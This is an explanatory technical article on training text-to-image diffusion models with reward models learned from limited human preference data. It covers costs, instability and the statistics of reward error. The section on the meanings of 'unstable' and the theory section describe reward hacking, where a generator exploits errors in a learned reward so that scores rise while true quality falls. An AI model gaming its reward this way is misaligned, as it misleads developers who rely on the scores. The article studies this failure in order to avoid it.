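# Training image generators with reward models learned from limited preference data: cost and instability

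## How preference data, reward models and image generators fit together

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned images. This trains a generator to produce images like those in its data, but much of that data is unattractive and carelessly captioned, so the generator may draw the wrong number of objects, deform a hand or leave out much of the prompt. Many developers therefore add a later round of training on human judgements of generated pictures.

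The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was adopted from language models. First, people look at pairs of images made for the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network called the reward model learns from these picks to give any image and its prompt a single score. The generator is then trained to make images that score well. For example, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes several reward models for Alibaba's generator, each trained on its own set of human annotations to score one quality, such as how well the image matches the prompt.

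Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, call the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF unstable and computationally expensive. Many papers add that both problems are worst when human choices are scarce. That scarcity can do harm at some stages of the process and hardly any at others.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. To train one, developers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

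$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so $x_1$ is nearly the clean image and the last mixture, $x_T$, is nearly pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the prompt $c$, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction.

Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the current image, the sampling program removes part of it and adds a little fresh randomness, and the result goes into the next step. Each step is thus a draw from a bell curve around the network's best guess:

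$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $\mu_\theta$ for the guess. Early steps settle the layout of the picture and later ones fill in detail. Lai and colleagues note that the original design typically takes 1,000 steps. Faster sampling methods need far fewer, but the steps still have to run in sequence, each with a pass through a large network. This makes it slow to produce a rollout, which is a complete image generated during training so that it can be scored.

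The stepwise process also makes it hard to compute the probability that a diffusion model produces a particular finished image, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every noisy path that could lead to it. The probability of a single step is easy to compute because each step is Gaussian, so much of the method below works with step probabilities instead.

Flow-matching models are closely related to diffusion models, but the network learns to predict a velocity instead of noise. This velocity carries noise towards an image, in the simplest version along a straight line. Sampling usually adds no randomness after the starting noise, which matters for one of the training methods below.

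### From comparisons to a score

A comparison is a record that a person, or sometimes a model, preferred one of two images made for the same prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the comparisons in *Pick-a-Pic* through a web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. After each pick, the application replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again until they changed the prompt.

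Other teams pay annotators. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed annotators four to nine images per prompt. The annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the whole set from best to worst. A ranking of $k$ images gives $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so nine images give up to 36. Those 36 comparisons carry less information than 36 independent ones because they share one prompt and nine images. For *OneReward*, Gong, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) asked only for the best and worst image under each criterion, and discarded the judgement when the candidates hardly differed.

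To get from choices to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A\succ B\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(c,A)-r(c,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $r(c,A)$ is the reward model's score for image A with prompt $c$, and $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become probable. For each comparison, with winner $x^w$ and loser $x^l$, the loss is

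$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores image A at 1.2 and image B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)\approx 0.69$, so the model predicts that people pick A 69% of the time. The loss is $-\log 0.69\approx 0.37$ if a person picks A and $-\log 0.31\approx 1.17$ if they pick B. The surprising choice also changes the scores more, because the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome. Choosing A widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.31, and choosing B narrows it with a gradient of size 0.69. Over many judgements of this pair, these gradients cancel out only when 69% of people choose A. For a tie, Kirstain and colleagues set the target at one half for each image, which draws the two scores together.

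The loss depends only on the difference between the two images' scores. Adding 100 to both would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of images unlike any in the comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores them.

A reward model usually starts from a backbone, a network that other researchers have already trained on images and text. Kirstain and colleagues started from CLIP, which turns a prompt and an image into two lists of numbers that are similar when the prompt matches the image. Their score is the inner product of the lists, multiplied by a learned constant. Xu and colleagues started from BLIP, another such network, and added a small network that produces the score. The backbone already relates words to pictures, so the comparisons only have to teach the model which images people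 prefer. This is why a reward model can be trained on far fewer examples than a generator.

### Training the generator on the score

In the second stage the reward model usually stays fixed and the generator changes. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the generator in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{c}\Big[\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

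The first term is the average score of the generator's images. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained generator's output distribution has moved from the original generator's. According to *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is there because a generator trained on the reward alone may overfit to it and lose skill that the original model had.

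The weight $\beta$ matters a great deal, and the exact solution of the objective shows how much:

$$\pi^*(x\mid c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

Suppose again that images A and B differ by 0.8 in score, and that the original generator is equally likely to produce either. The ideal trained generator makes A about 2.2 times as often as B with $\beta=1$, and about 3,000 times as often with $\beta=0.1$. If the 0.8 gap was an error of the reward model, a small $\beta$ turns that modest error into a near-total bias towards A over B. A large $\beta$ limits the effect of such errors, but also limits what the generator can gain from a reward model that is right. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same solution for the ideal generator and trains the generator on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

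The KL divergence between two diffusion models' finished images is impractical to compute directly because it depends on image probabilities that are hard to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that it is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, and they penalise that sum instead. When both models use the same noise level $\sigma_t$, each term is the squared distance between their predictions at that step, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$.

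Researchers have two main ways of raising the score. Policy gradients treat the making of an image as a series of decisions. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as follows: the situation at each moment is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image; and the reward is zero until the last step, when the finished picture receives its score. The direction in which to change the generator is then

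$$\mathbb E\Big[\,r(c,x_0)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

The training program makes a batch of rollouts, scores them, and raises the probability of every step that led to a high-scoring image. It needs only the per-step probabilities, which are easy to compute, and the reward model's score, so Black and colleagues could use even the size of an image's compressed file as a reward. But each sequence gets only one score. If an image scores well because of a lucky early step, the later steps get the same credit, and the estimate of how to change the generator is noisy unless the batch is large.

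The formula also holds only for rollouts from the current generator, so strictly, each batch can be used for only one update. To reuse a batch, a program can reweight its rollouts by the ratio of the new probability of each step to the old one, but the estimate becomes inaccurate when the generator has changed a lot. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. It also commonly trains an additional network to predict the expected score, so that it can reward images for scoring above the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the additional network. It generates several images for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

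Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores are. Four images with scores of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 receive relative scores of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If the scores were a hundred times closer together, the relative scores would be the same. When the images in a group are of nearly equal quality, GRPO can therefore train just as strongly on differences that are mostly noise from the reward model.

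Policy gradients require random sampling steps, but ordinary flow-matching models sample deterministically. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that Flow-GRPO, a 2025 adaptation, makes the sampling random while keeping the same distribution of images at every noise level.

The other way to raise the score uses the fact that the reward model is a neural network. A program can calculate how the score would change with each small change to the image, then send that gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. This gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters directly, whereas a policy gradient method has to estimate it from many scored images. Gong and colleagues argue that GRPO often converges more slowly for this reason.

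The full calculation keeps the intermediate results of every step in memory. Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients partly because they thought this wasted memory and was prone to numerical problems. Later methods go back through fewer steps. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes DRaFT among the gradient-based methods, and one version of DRaFT goes back through only the last few steps. ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, goes back through just one. It denoises without tracking gradients up to a randomly chosen late step, estimates the finished image from there, scores that estimate, and corrects the generator through that single step. All these methods need a differentiable reward, which rules out file size. The generator also follows the reward model's gradient exactly, even where it leads towards high scores and bad pictures.

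### What "limited" and "unstable" can mean

"Limited preference data" can refer to quite different shortages in different papers. The simplest is a small number of comparisons, which makes the reward model's scores depend heavily on which people and which pairs were sampled.

A large preference dataset can also still cover few prompts. *FestDPO* (2026) reports that Pick-a-Pic v2 has 851,293 pairs but only 58,960 prompts, or about 14 comparisons per prompt. This is unsurprising, since users of the web application stayed with one prompt for multiple rounds. Kirstain and colleagues gave each comparison less weight the more often its prompt occurred, to keep their reward model from overfitting to a small set of prompts.

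A reward model's reliability also depends on which generators made the images it was trained on. Pick-a-Pic's images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, all released in 2023 or earlier. A reward model fitted to them learns from the mistakes of old models, and newer generators make different ones. Lai and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require pairs from the generator being trained, but that pairs from similar models make the reward more reliable where it will be used. Lamba and colleagues warn that a fixed set of comparisons may also become less relevant as training changes the generator. Collecting another hundred thousand judgements of old images would do little to fix these problems.

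Label noise also limits preference data, because it reduces the information in each comparison. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. If every pair has a truly better image and annotators err independently at the same rate, each label is right about 78% of the time. Some of the disagreement reflects different tastes rather than error, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the user identifiers in Pick-a-Pic to fit rewards to individual users. Gong and colleagues discard near-ties, which makes the remaining labels less noisy but leaves fewer of them.

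"Unstable" is also a loose term, and it can describe the fitting of the reward model. Xu and colleagues report that theirs converged quickly and then overfitted, and that it was sensitive to the learning rate and batch size. They froze part of the backbone and searched systematically for workable settings. A small preference dataset is an obvious possible cause, since a large network can memorise a few thousand choices without learning the reasons for them.

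Instability can also mean that the generator's own training diverges or collapses. The score swings or plunges, the images become incoherent, or the generator returns near-copies of one picture whatever the starting noise. Noisy gradient estimates, overly large updates or numerical problems in a long chain of steps can cause this. None of these causes involves human data, so they can also affect a generator trained to minimise file size, which a computer measures without error. More preference comparisons might smooth the reward a little, but they would not shorten the chain of steps or enlarge the training batch.

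Finally, some authors use "instability" for overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking, the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality stalls or falls. Ma and colleagues list reward hacking among the "instabilities" that static reward models and fixed feedback can bring. Yet training itself may run smoothly as the generator makes more and more images that the reward model scores too highly. This failure depends on an error in the reward, so a shortage of data in any of the four senses could plausibly bring it on sooner. The reward curve looks the same as in a successful run, so distinguishing the two requires new judgements of the images, from people or a stand-in for them.

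## Who says the method is too costly, and where the money and computing go

Papers that call RLHF expensive or unstable for image generators often propose a replacement. Four of them, published between 2023 and 2026, each introduce a version of DPO and describe RLHF's faults in a few sentences of background. They attribute those faults to different causes, none of which is a small preference dataset.

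### The complaint and its sources

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, make the fullest case that the method is too costly. They write that a good reward model "demands extensive datasets, optimal architecture, and manual hyperparameter tuning", where hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training. In their example, a team that wants fewer deformed bodies in its pictures would have to collect many deformed and undeformed images made from identical prompts, then build a network that learns to prefer the undeformed ones. This is plausible, especially for a task that no public reward model covers, but Yang and colleagues give no price, GPU-hours or citation to support it. Their own method avoids training a reward model but still needs people to label images by choosing between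 them.

Critics also object to the cost of getting enough preference data. A team with only a few thousand comparisons has avoided most of that cost, and is more likely to have trouble with a bad reward model than with an expensive one.

Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, object to keeping a reward model running while the generator trains. They write, without a citation or a figure, that this "incurs high computational costs" and can make optimisation unstable. Just before this, they cite four papers as examples of methods based on PPO, but at least two don't use PPO. One sends the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps, and another uses the reward to weight an ordinary training loss. Their own method doesn't avoid this computation either, since a reward model scores images throughout training. Keeping a fixed network in memory can't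 by itself make training unstable, but the network's scores can if they are wrong or if the training method uses them badly.

In *InPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe methods that backpropagate the reward into the generator, such as DRaFT, as unstable and memory-intensive, citing another paper for the instability. They also argue that the long chain of denoising steps limits how well policy gradients work. Training the reward model on more comparisons, even ten times as many, would not remove these problems.

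In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) write that methods with a reward model are "known to suffer from unstable training" and from overoptimisation. They cite two papers from 2025 for this but don't measure either problem in those methods.

In *Towards Better Alignment*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute unstable training to the heavy noise in the early denoising steps and to "sparse" rewards. By "sparse" they mean that each image gets a single score after its last step, not that human judgements are scarce. Neither of the two rewards in their experiments was fitted to human comparisons, so more preference data would not have changed either one. CLIPScore is the similarity that CLIP finds between the prompt and the image. For BERTScore, a vision–language model describes the image in words and a second network measures how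 well the description matches the prompt. Hu and colleagues recommend CLIPScore because they found BERTScore unstable.

Their baseline, the policy gradient method DDPO from Black and colleagues, did not collapse either. DDPO improved the generator, though it made the images less varied. On prompts not used in training, it raised the average CLIPScore from 0.3515 to 0.3698 for one type of prompt and by smaller amounts for the other two.

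The other paper that Kang and colleagues cite, *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (2025), supports the second half of their sentence. In it, Kim, Kim and Park say that fine-tuning often leads to overoptimisation. They propose steering the generator while it makes an image, with no training.

Complaints about labelling go back further. Xu and colleagues warn that annotation takes months, because a team has to set criteria, recruit and train experts, and check their answers. They cite OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, so this part of the argument came from work on language models. They then did this work for images themselves and published some of the details, so they are a better source on cost than most papers that criticise the method.

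In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) reject what they call a common belief that reinforcement learning is inefficient and slow to converge. Working mainly at Pinterest, they trained Stable Diffusion 2 on about 1.5 million user prompts, with ImageReward supplying the scores. Their policy gradient method converged in about 1,000 training steps, while DRaFT took about 4,000. However, their method took more computing time, at 12.1 hours compared with 8.4 for DRaFT on the same number of GPUs.

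### What each stage costs

Published figures give at least a rough estimate of the money or computing each stage uses. Several come from Xu and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues. For the computing used by rollouts, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the settings used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, with GRPO.

| Stage | Published figure | Cost with fewer comparisons |
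|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Xu and colleagues: two months for 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts | Falls, except for set-up |
| Fitting the reward model | Xu and colleagues: four A100 GPUs with 40 GB each | Falls |
| Searching for its settings | Xu and colleagues: a grid of learning rates, batch sizes and shares of frozen layers | Falls per trial, but the number of trials may rise |
| Holding the judge in memory | Hu and colleagues: a seven-billion-parameter model at half precision, about 14 GB of weights | Stays the same |
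| Generating rollouts | Liu and colleagues: 24 images per prompt with 10 denoising steps each, on 24 A800 GPUs | Stays the same per image |
| Updating the generator | Xu and colleagues: eight A100 GPUs with 40 GB each | Stays the same per update |
| Rollouts and updates together | Zhang and colleagues: 128 A100 GPUs with 80 GB each for 12.1 hours, or about 1,550 GPU-hours | Stays the same for a run of fixed length |

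Xu and colleagues began with 10,000 prompts and 177,304 possible pairs of images, and the labelling took two months. A data annotation company helped them recruit the annotators, who trained on written guidelines. Quality inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back for relabelling. A project with a tenth of the prompts would still need the guidelines, the labelling software and the training, so it would cost less in total but more per comparison.

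Xu and colleagues don't say what their labelling cost, but a rough calculation suggests that labelling a dataset of this size probably costs more than one large training run. Zhang and colleagues used 1,550 GPU-hours, which at an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour comes to about $3,100, or 35 cents for each of 8,878 labelled prompts. At a wage of $6 an hour, that pays for three and a half minutes of work. In that time an annotator would have to classify the prompt, then rate and rank all its images, and an inspector would have to check the result. If labelling does cost more than training, a team that collects fewer comparisons reduces what may be its largest expense.

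Many teams don't pay for labels. Zhang and colleagues downloaded ImageReward. Liu and colleagues had three tasks, only one of which concerned human taste, and for that one they downloaded PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues fitted to Pick-a-Pic. The other two used rules, such as counting the wrong characters in a rendered sign. Whoever builds the first reward model for a task pays for the labelling, and later users can reuse the model.

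Fitting the reward model takes little computing by comparison. Xu and colleagues held back 6,399 comparisons for testing, which left about 130,500. With 64 comparisons in a batch, one pass through them takes about 2,040 updates. Freezing 70% of the backbone's transformer layers also reduces the computing needed for each update. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons would need about 160 updates per pass.

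Searching for good settings multiplies that figure. Xu and colleagues don't report how many combinations they tried, but testing three values for each of the three settings would take 27 trial fits. This supports Yang and colleagues' point about manual tuning, but each trial gets shorter as the dataset shrinks.

Memory use depends on the size of the networks. A reward model with a billion parameters takes up 2 GB at two bytes per parameter, whether it was trained on a thousand comparisons or a million. The largest judge in the table, the vision–language model behind BERTScore, was not trained on any image comparisons for this task. The generator usually needs far more memory than the judge, because training has to store intermediate results as well as weights. Yang and colleagues estimate that storing these results for every denoising step would take over 100 GB, even in a method without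 a reward model. A shortage of comparisons could affect memory use only if it led a team to choose a larger backbone, in the hope that it had already learned more about images.

The amount of computing needed to train the generator depends heavily on the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods with the same copy of ImageReward, all on 128 GPUs. Multiplying their hours by the number of GPUs gives about 880 GPU-hours for ReFL, 1,080 for DRaFT and 1,550 for their own policy gradient method. Generating a large set of images from the original model, then training on them with more weight on those that score well, took about 4,330 GPU-hours. RAFT, which repeatedly trains the generator on its own best-scoring images, diverged after about 700. Among the four methods that converged, the slowest took almost five times as many GPU-hours as the fastest, with the same preference data.

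### A budget worked by hand

The cost of training a generator on a learned reward has a simple structure. Let $N$ be the number of rollouts and $T$ the number of denoising steps in each. If one step costs $g$ to generate and $u$ to train on, and scoring one finished image costs $s$, the total is

$$C = N\,(T g + T u + s)$$

This formula doesn't include the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so that number can affect the total only by changing a quantity that is included.

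For each prompt, Liu and colleagues' program makes 24 images with 10 denoising steps each, which takes 240 passes through the generator. The reward model then scores each image in one pass, for 24 passes in total. A batch of 1,000 prompts would need 240,000 generator passes and 24,000 reward passes before any learning takes place.

The update then runs the generator another 240 times per prompt, because the GRPO objective covers all ten steps of every image. Each run also needs a gradient calculation, which takes roughly as much computing as one to two ordinary passes. The KL penalty adds 240 passes through the original generator, for comparison. Altogether, one prompt takes the equivalent of about 960 to 1,200 generator passes. Even if a reward pass took as much computing as a generator pass, scoring would account for only 2% to 2.5% of the work. Many samplers also run the generator twice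 per step, once with the prompt and once without it, which would shrink that share further.

The complaint about hosting costs is therefore hard to accept as a general rule, though it is more convincing for large judges. To compute BERTScore, a seven-billion-parameter model has to write a description one token at a time, so scoring can take up a noticeable part of the run. That scoring time is due to the judge's size, and a small network fitted to the same number of comparisons would need little computing to run.

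The number of denoising steps matters far more. Liu and colleagues' generator normally takes 40 steps, which would mean 960 generator passes per prompt for the rollouts alone. They found that training with 10 steps was more than four times as fast and did not lower the final reward. The ten-step images had visible faults, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better than the others. Cutting to five steps did not reliably save more time.

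A complete run shows the same imbalance. Hu and colleagues measured their results after 25,600 reward queries, with 20 denoising steps per image, so the rollouts took 512,000 generator passes and the scoring took 25,600 reward-model passes. This was a small academic experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and one of its prompt sets combined 45 animals with three activities. Yet its rollouts alone took about twice as many network passes as one epoch of training ImageReward, which involves at most 261,000 images. Halving ImageReward's dataset would save about 130,000 reward-model passes per epoch but would not reduce the number of generator passes.

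Larger runs widen the gap, because training a generator needs prompts but no new labels. Zhang and colleagues used about 170 times as many prompts as Xu and colleagues had labelled. The extra prompts took computing time, and the reward model had to score images for many prompts that no annotator had seen.

### How scarcity could still raise the bill

Fewer comparisons lower the direct costs or leave them unchanged, but a shortage could make the whole project more expensive if the team has to repeat work.

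The search for the reward model's settings may take longer because small test sets give noisy results. Suppose a reward model picks the right image in 65% of held-out comparisons. The standard error of that percentage is about 0.6 points with 6,399 comparisons in the test set but about 2.1 points with 500, so a team using the smaller set can't tell whether a one-point improvement comes from better settings or from luck. Comparisons that share a prompt aren't independent, which makes the true uncertainty larger in both cases. The team can repeat each fit with different splits of the data, and ten repeats on a thirteenth of the data still take less computing than one fit on all of it. The greater danger is that the team picks poor settings and finds out only after an expensive generator run.

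*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that training an image generator with a reward model ties the reward to that generator, so a team has to repeat the training for every model, reward and version.

The argument in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* also applies to rewards learned from plentiful data, but a team that keeps correcting a weak reward model goes through more versions of it. At the scale of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each version would add about 1,550 GPU-hours.

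Runs may also fail outright and need a restart. If one run in ten fails, a team needs 1.1 attempts on average to get a good one. If half fail, it needs two, and the computing bill nearly doubles. An unreliable reward model might well raise the failure rate, but the published failures have other causes. RAFT diverged on the same reward model that worked for four other methods, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to RAFT training on a narrowing set of its own images. Xu and colleagues found ReFL very unstable when they used only the gradient from the last denoising step, and they fixed this by choosing a late step at random. Liu and colleagues saw training fail, with the reward falling to zero, when they added too much randomness to the sampling. All three groups changed or compared training methods while keeping the reward fixed, so their results can't show how often a reward fitted to less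 data would have made a run fail.

A team that distrusts its reward model can strengthen the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues report that a suitable penalty let them reach the same high reward while preserving image quality and variety, but that training took longer. A shortage of comparisons could therefore lengthen a run by making a stronger penalty necessary. However, they used a penalty weight of only 0.01 for PickScore, the reward learned from people, and 0.04 for the two tasks with rule-based rewards. These weights are roughly comparable across tasks because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. Rewards that involve no human data can evidently need at least as strong a penalty as those learned from people.

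Another precaution is to have people look at the images during training and stop when quality begins to fall. For their final evaluation, Zhang and colleagues showed raters images for 400 prompts and collected five judgements on each, or 2,000 for every pair of models. Ten checks of that size would take 20,000 judgements, which is about 15% of the comparisons behind ImageReward but twice the size of a 10,000-comparison dataset. A team short of labels would struggle to collect that many. It could collect 100 judgements per check instead, but the standard error would then be about five percentage points, so it would notice only a large drop in quality.

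Early stopping also saves computing. If a reward model fitted to few comparisons stops being useful a third of the way through a 12-hour run, the team can end the run after four hours. The scarcity of data then makes the run cheaper and the improvement smaller, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint.

Repeated rounds of labelling are the clearest way for costs to rise. Suppose a team collects 10,000 comparisons, fits a reward model, trains the generator, and then finds that the new images score well because of the reward model's mistakes. It labels another 10,000 comparisons and repeats the process until it has 40,000. At the pace of Xu and colleagues' annotators, each round of labelling would take between four and five days. Refitting the reward model would take little computing, but the team would have trained the generator four times, using about 6,200 GPU-hours in total if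 each run were the size of Zhang and colleagues'. A team that collected all 40,000 comparisons at the outset might have needed only one run.

The first team's extra money would buy comparisons of the kinds of images its generator now makes. The team could also cut the cost by continuing from the latest generator instead of the original one. A team with a very large dataset may also need new rounds as its generator changes.

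## Theory: how few comparisons distort a reward and the training that follows

A shortage of comparisons barely changes the cost of a single training run, so any harm to the generator comes mainly from errors in the reward model's scores. Statistical theory describes how those errors arise and what happens when training optimises the flawed scores. Most of the theorems come from work on language models, but much of the reasoning assumes only a prompt, a set of possible outputs and a score, so it also applies to images.

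### How wrong a score can be

Suppose people compare images A and B $n$ times, and A wins $k$ times. If each image has its own free score, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted chance of A winning equals its share of wins. The fitted gap between the scores is therefore

$$\hat\Delta=\log\frac{k}{n-k}$$

The reliability of this estimate depends on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each comparison adds $p(1-p)$ to the curvature, where $p$ is the true chance that A wins. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive this curvature as a step towards a more general bound. When $n$ is reasonably large, the standard error is approximately

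$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

If 70% of people prefer A, the true gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. The standard error is 0.49 after 20 comparisons and 0.15 after 200. With 20 comparisons, the fitted gap could easily fall between −0.11 and 1.80, implying that 47% to 86% of people prefer A. With 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

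The size of a reward gap is hardest to measure when people clearly prefer one image. If 95% prefer A, 20 comparisons will almost certainly identify the winner, but the standard error of the estimated gap is 1.03, about twice as large as before. This error matters because most training methods use the size of the gap as well as its direction.

With very few comparisons the approximation fails, because the fitted gap can be infinite. If A wins three comparisons out of three, the loss is $-3\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ grows, so no finite gap fits best. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, which makes the true gap 0.85. A then wins all three comparisons 34% of the time ($0.7^3$) and loses all three 3% of the time, so the fitted gap is infinite 37% of the time. Otherwise the vote is two to one, and the fitted gap is 0.69 in favor of the image with more votes, so three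 comparisons never give the true gap.

Suppose 70% of people prefer image A and 30% prefer image B. A unanimous vote usually identifies the right winner, but if A wins every comparison, the fitted model predicts that everyone prefers A. Small datasets produce overconfident scores because unanimous votes are more likely with few comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the chance that A wins them all is below 0.1%.

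Real preference datasets rarely have even three comparisons of the same pair. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note that a typical language-model dataset uses each output in only one comparison, so $N$ outputs give $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each output would take at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. They contrast these datasets with a public chatbot leaderboard, which had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models.

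Rankings such as those of Xu and colleagues compare each image with several others, but they don't remove the problem. Within one annotator's ranking, each image beats every image ranked below it. If each image's score could be set independently, training could keep lowering the loss by spreading the scores further apart.

Reward models avoid much of this trouble because they calculate every score from features that many images share. A model can learn from hundreds of pairs that people dislike deformed hands, even if each pair appears only once. The accuracy of its scores then depends on how many comparisons provide evidence about each feature.

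This protection weakens when the dataset is small relative to the number of features. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 1,000 features and there are only 500 comparisons. Unless the feature differences are linearly dependent, some set of weights will reproduce every label, including the mistaken ones, and multiplying those weights by ten will lower the loss further. This would happen even if people had picked images at random. A fine-tuned backbone has far more than 1,000 adjustable parameters, so it can memorise much larger datasets.

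Developers limit overconfidence partly by stopping training early. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) prove in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that, in a simplified setting, the gap between two options after one gradient step from equal scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins. So an option with one comparison can't move far from its starting score. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead adds a KL term to the reward model's own loss so that the best fit stays finite.

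A simple correction is to add one imaginary win for each image, which makes the fitted gap finite but can still leave it too large. A 3–0 vote becomes 4–1, and the fitted gap becomes $\log 4\approx1.39$, still well above 0.85. If the less popular image won all three votes, the correction would reduce the error but leave the wrong image ahead.

The harm from overconfidence also depends on how the generator is trained. The ideal generator makes each image with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so doubling every reward gap has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A uniformly overconfident reward model therefore weakens the KL penalty, which raising $\beta$ can offset. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes uniform overconfidence from the relative scores. Neither raising $\beta$ nor dividing by the standard deviation fixes uneven overconfidence,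 where the gaps are huge for a few unanimous pairs but accurate for pairs that people compared hundreds of times.

### Features the comparisons hardly cover

A preference dataset can be large and still contain almost no evidence about a feature that matters. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study two methods that fit a reward to the same comparisons. One uses the best-fitting reward unchanged, and the other subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. They prove that the first can keep failing however many comparisons there are, in a case where the second succeeds.

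The proof uses four abstract options, which can be pictured as images that are oversaturated, sharp, both or neither. Oversaturation lowers true quality by 1, and sharpness raises it by 0.1.

| Image | Oversaturated | Sharp | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The dataset has $n$ comparisons. All but one are between A and B, which differ only in sharpness. The other one is between B and C, and it is the only evidence about oversaturation. The best image, D, is not in any of the comparisons.

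B is one point worse than C, but under the Bradley–Terry model it still wins a single comparison 27% of the time. When that happens, the best-fitting reward treats oversaturation as an advantage, and a generator that always makes the highest-scoring image will make an oversaturated one, which is at least one point worse than D. Zhu and colleagues show that the average loss of quality stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes. Even a million more comparisons of A with B would improve only the estimate of the value of sharpness, because they contain no information about oversaturation.

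The pessimistic method works out which weights are reasonably consistent with the comparisons, then judges each policy by the worst of them. The uncertainty about sharpness shrinks as $n$ grows, so D's deduction shrinks too. The uncertainty about oversaturation does not shrink, because it always rests on one comparison, so A and B keep a large deduction. The method therefore ends up choosing D. Leaving out constants and the terms for the confidence level, the bound on its loss is

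$$\text{loss}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\cdot\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(\text{best image})\big]\Big\|$$

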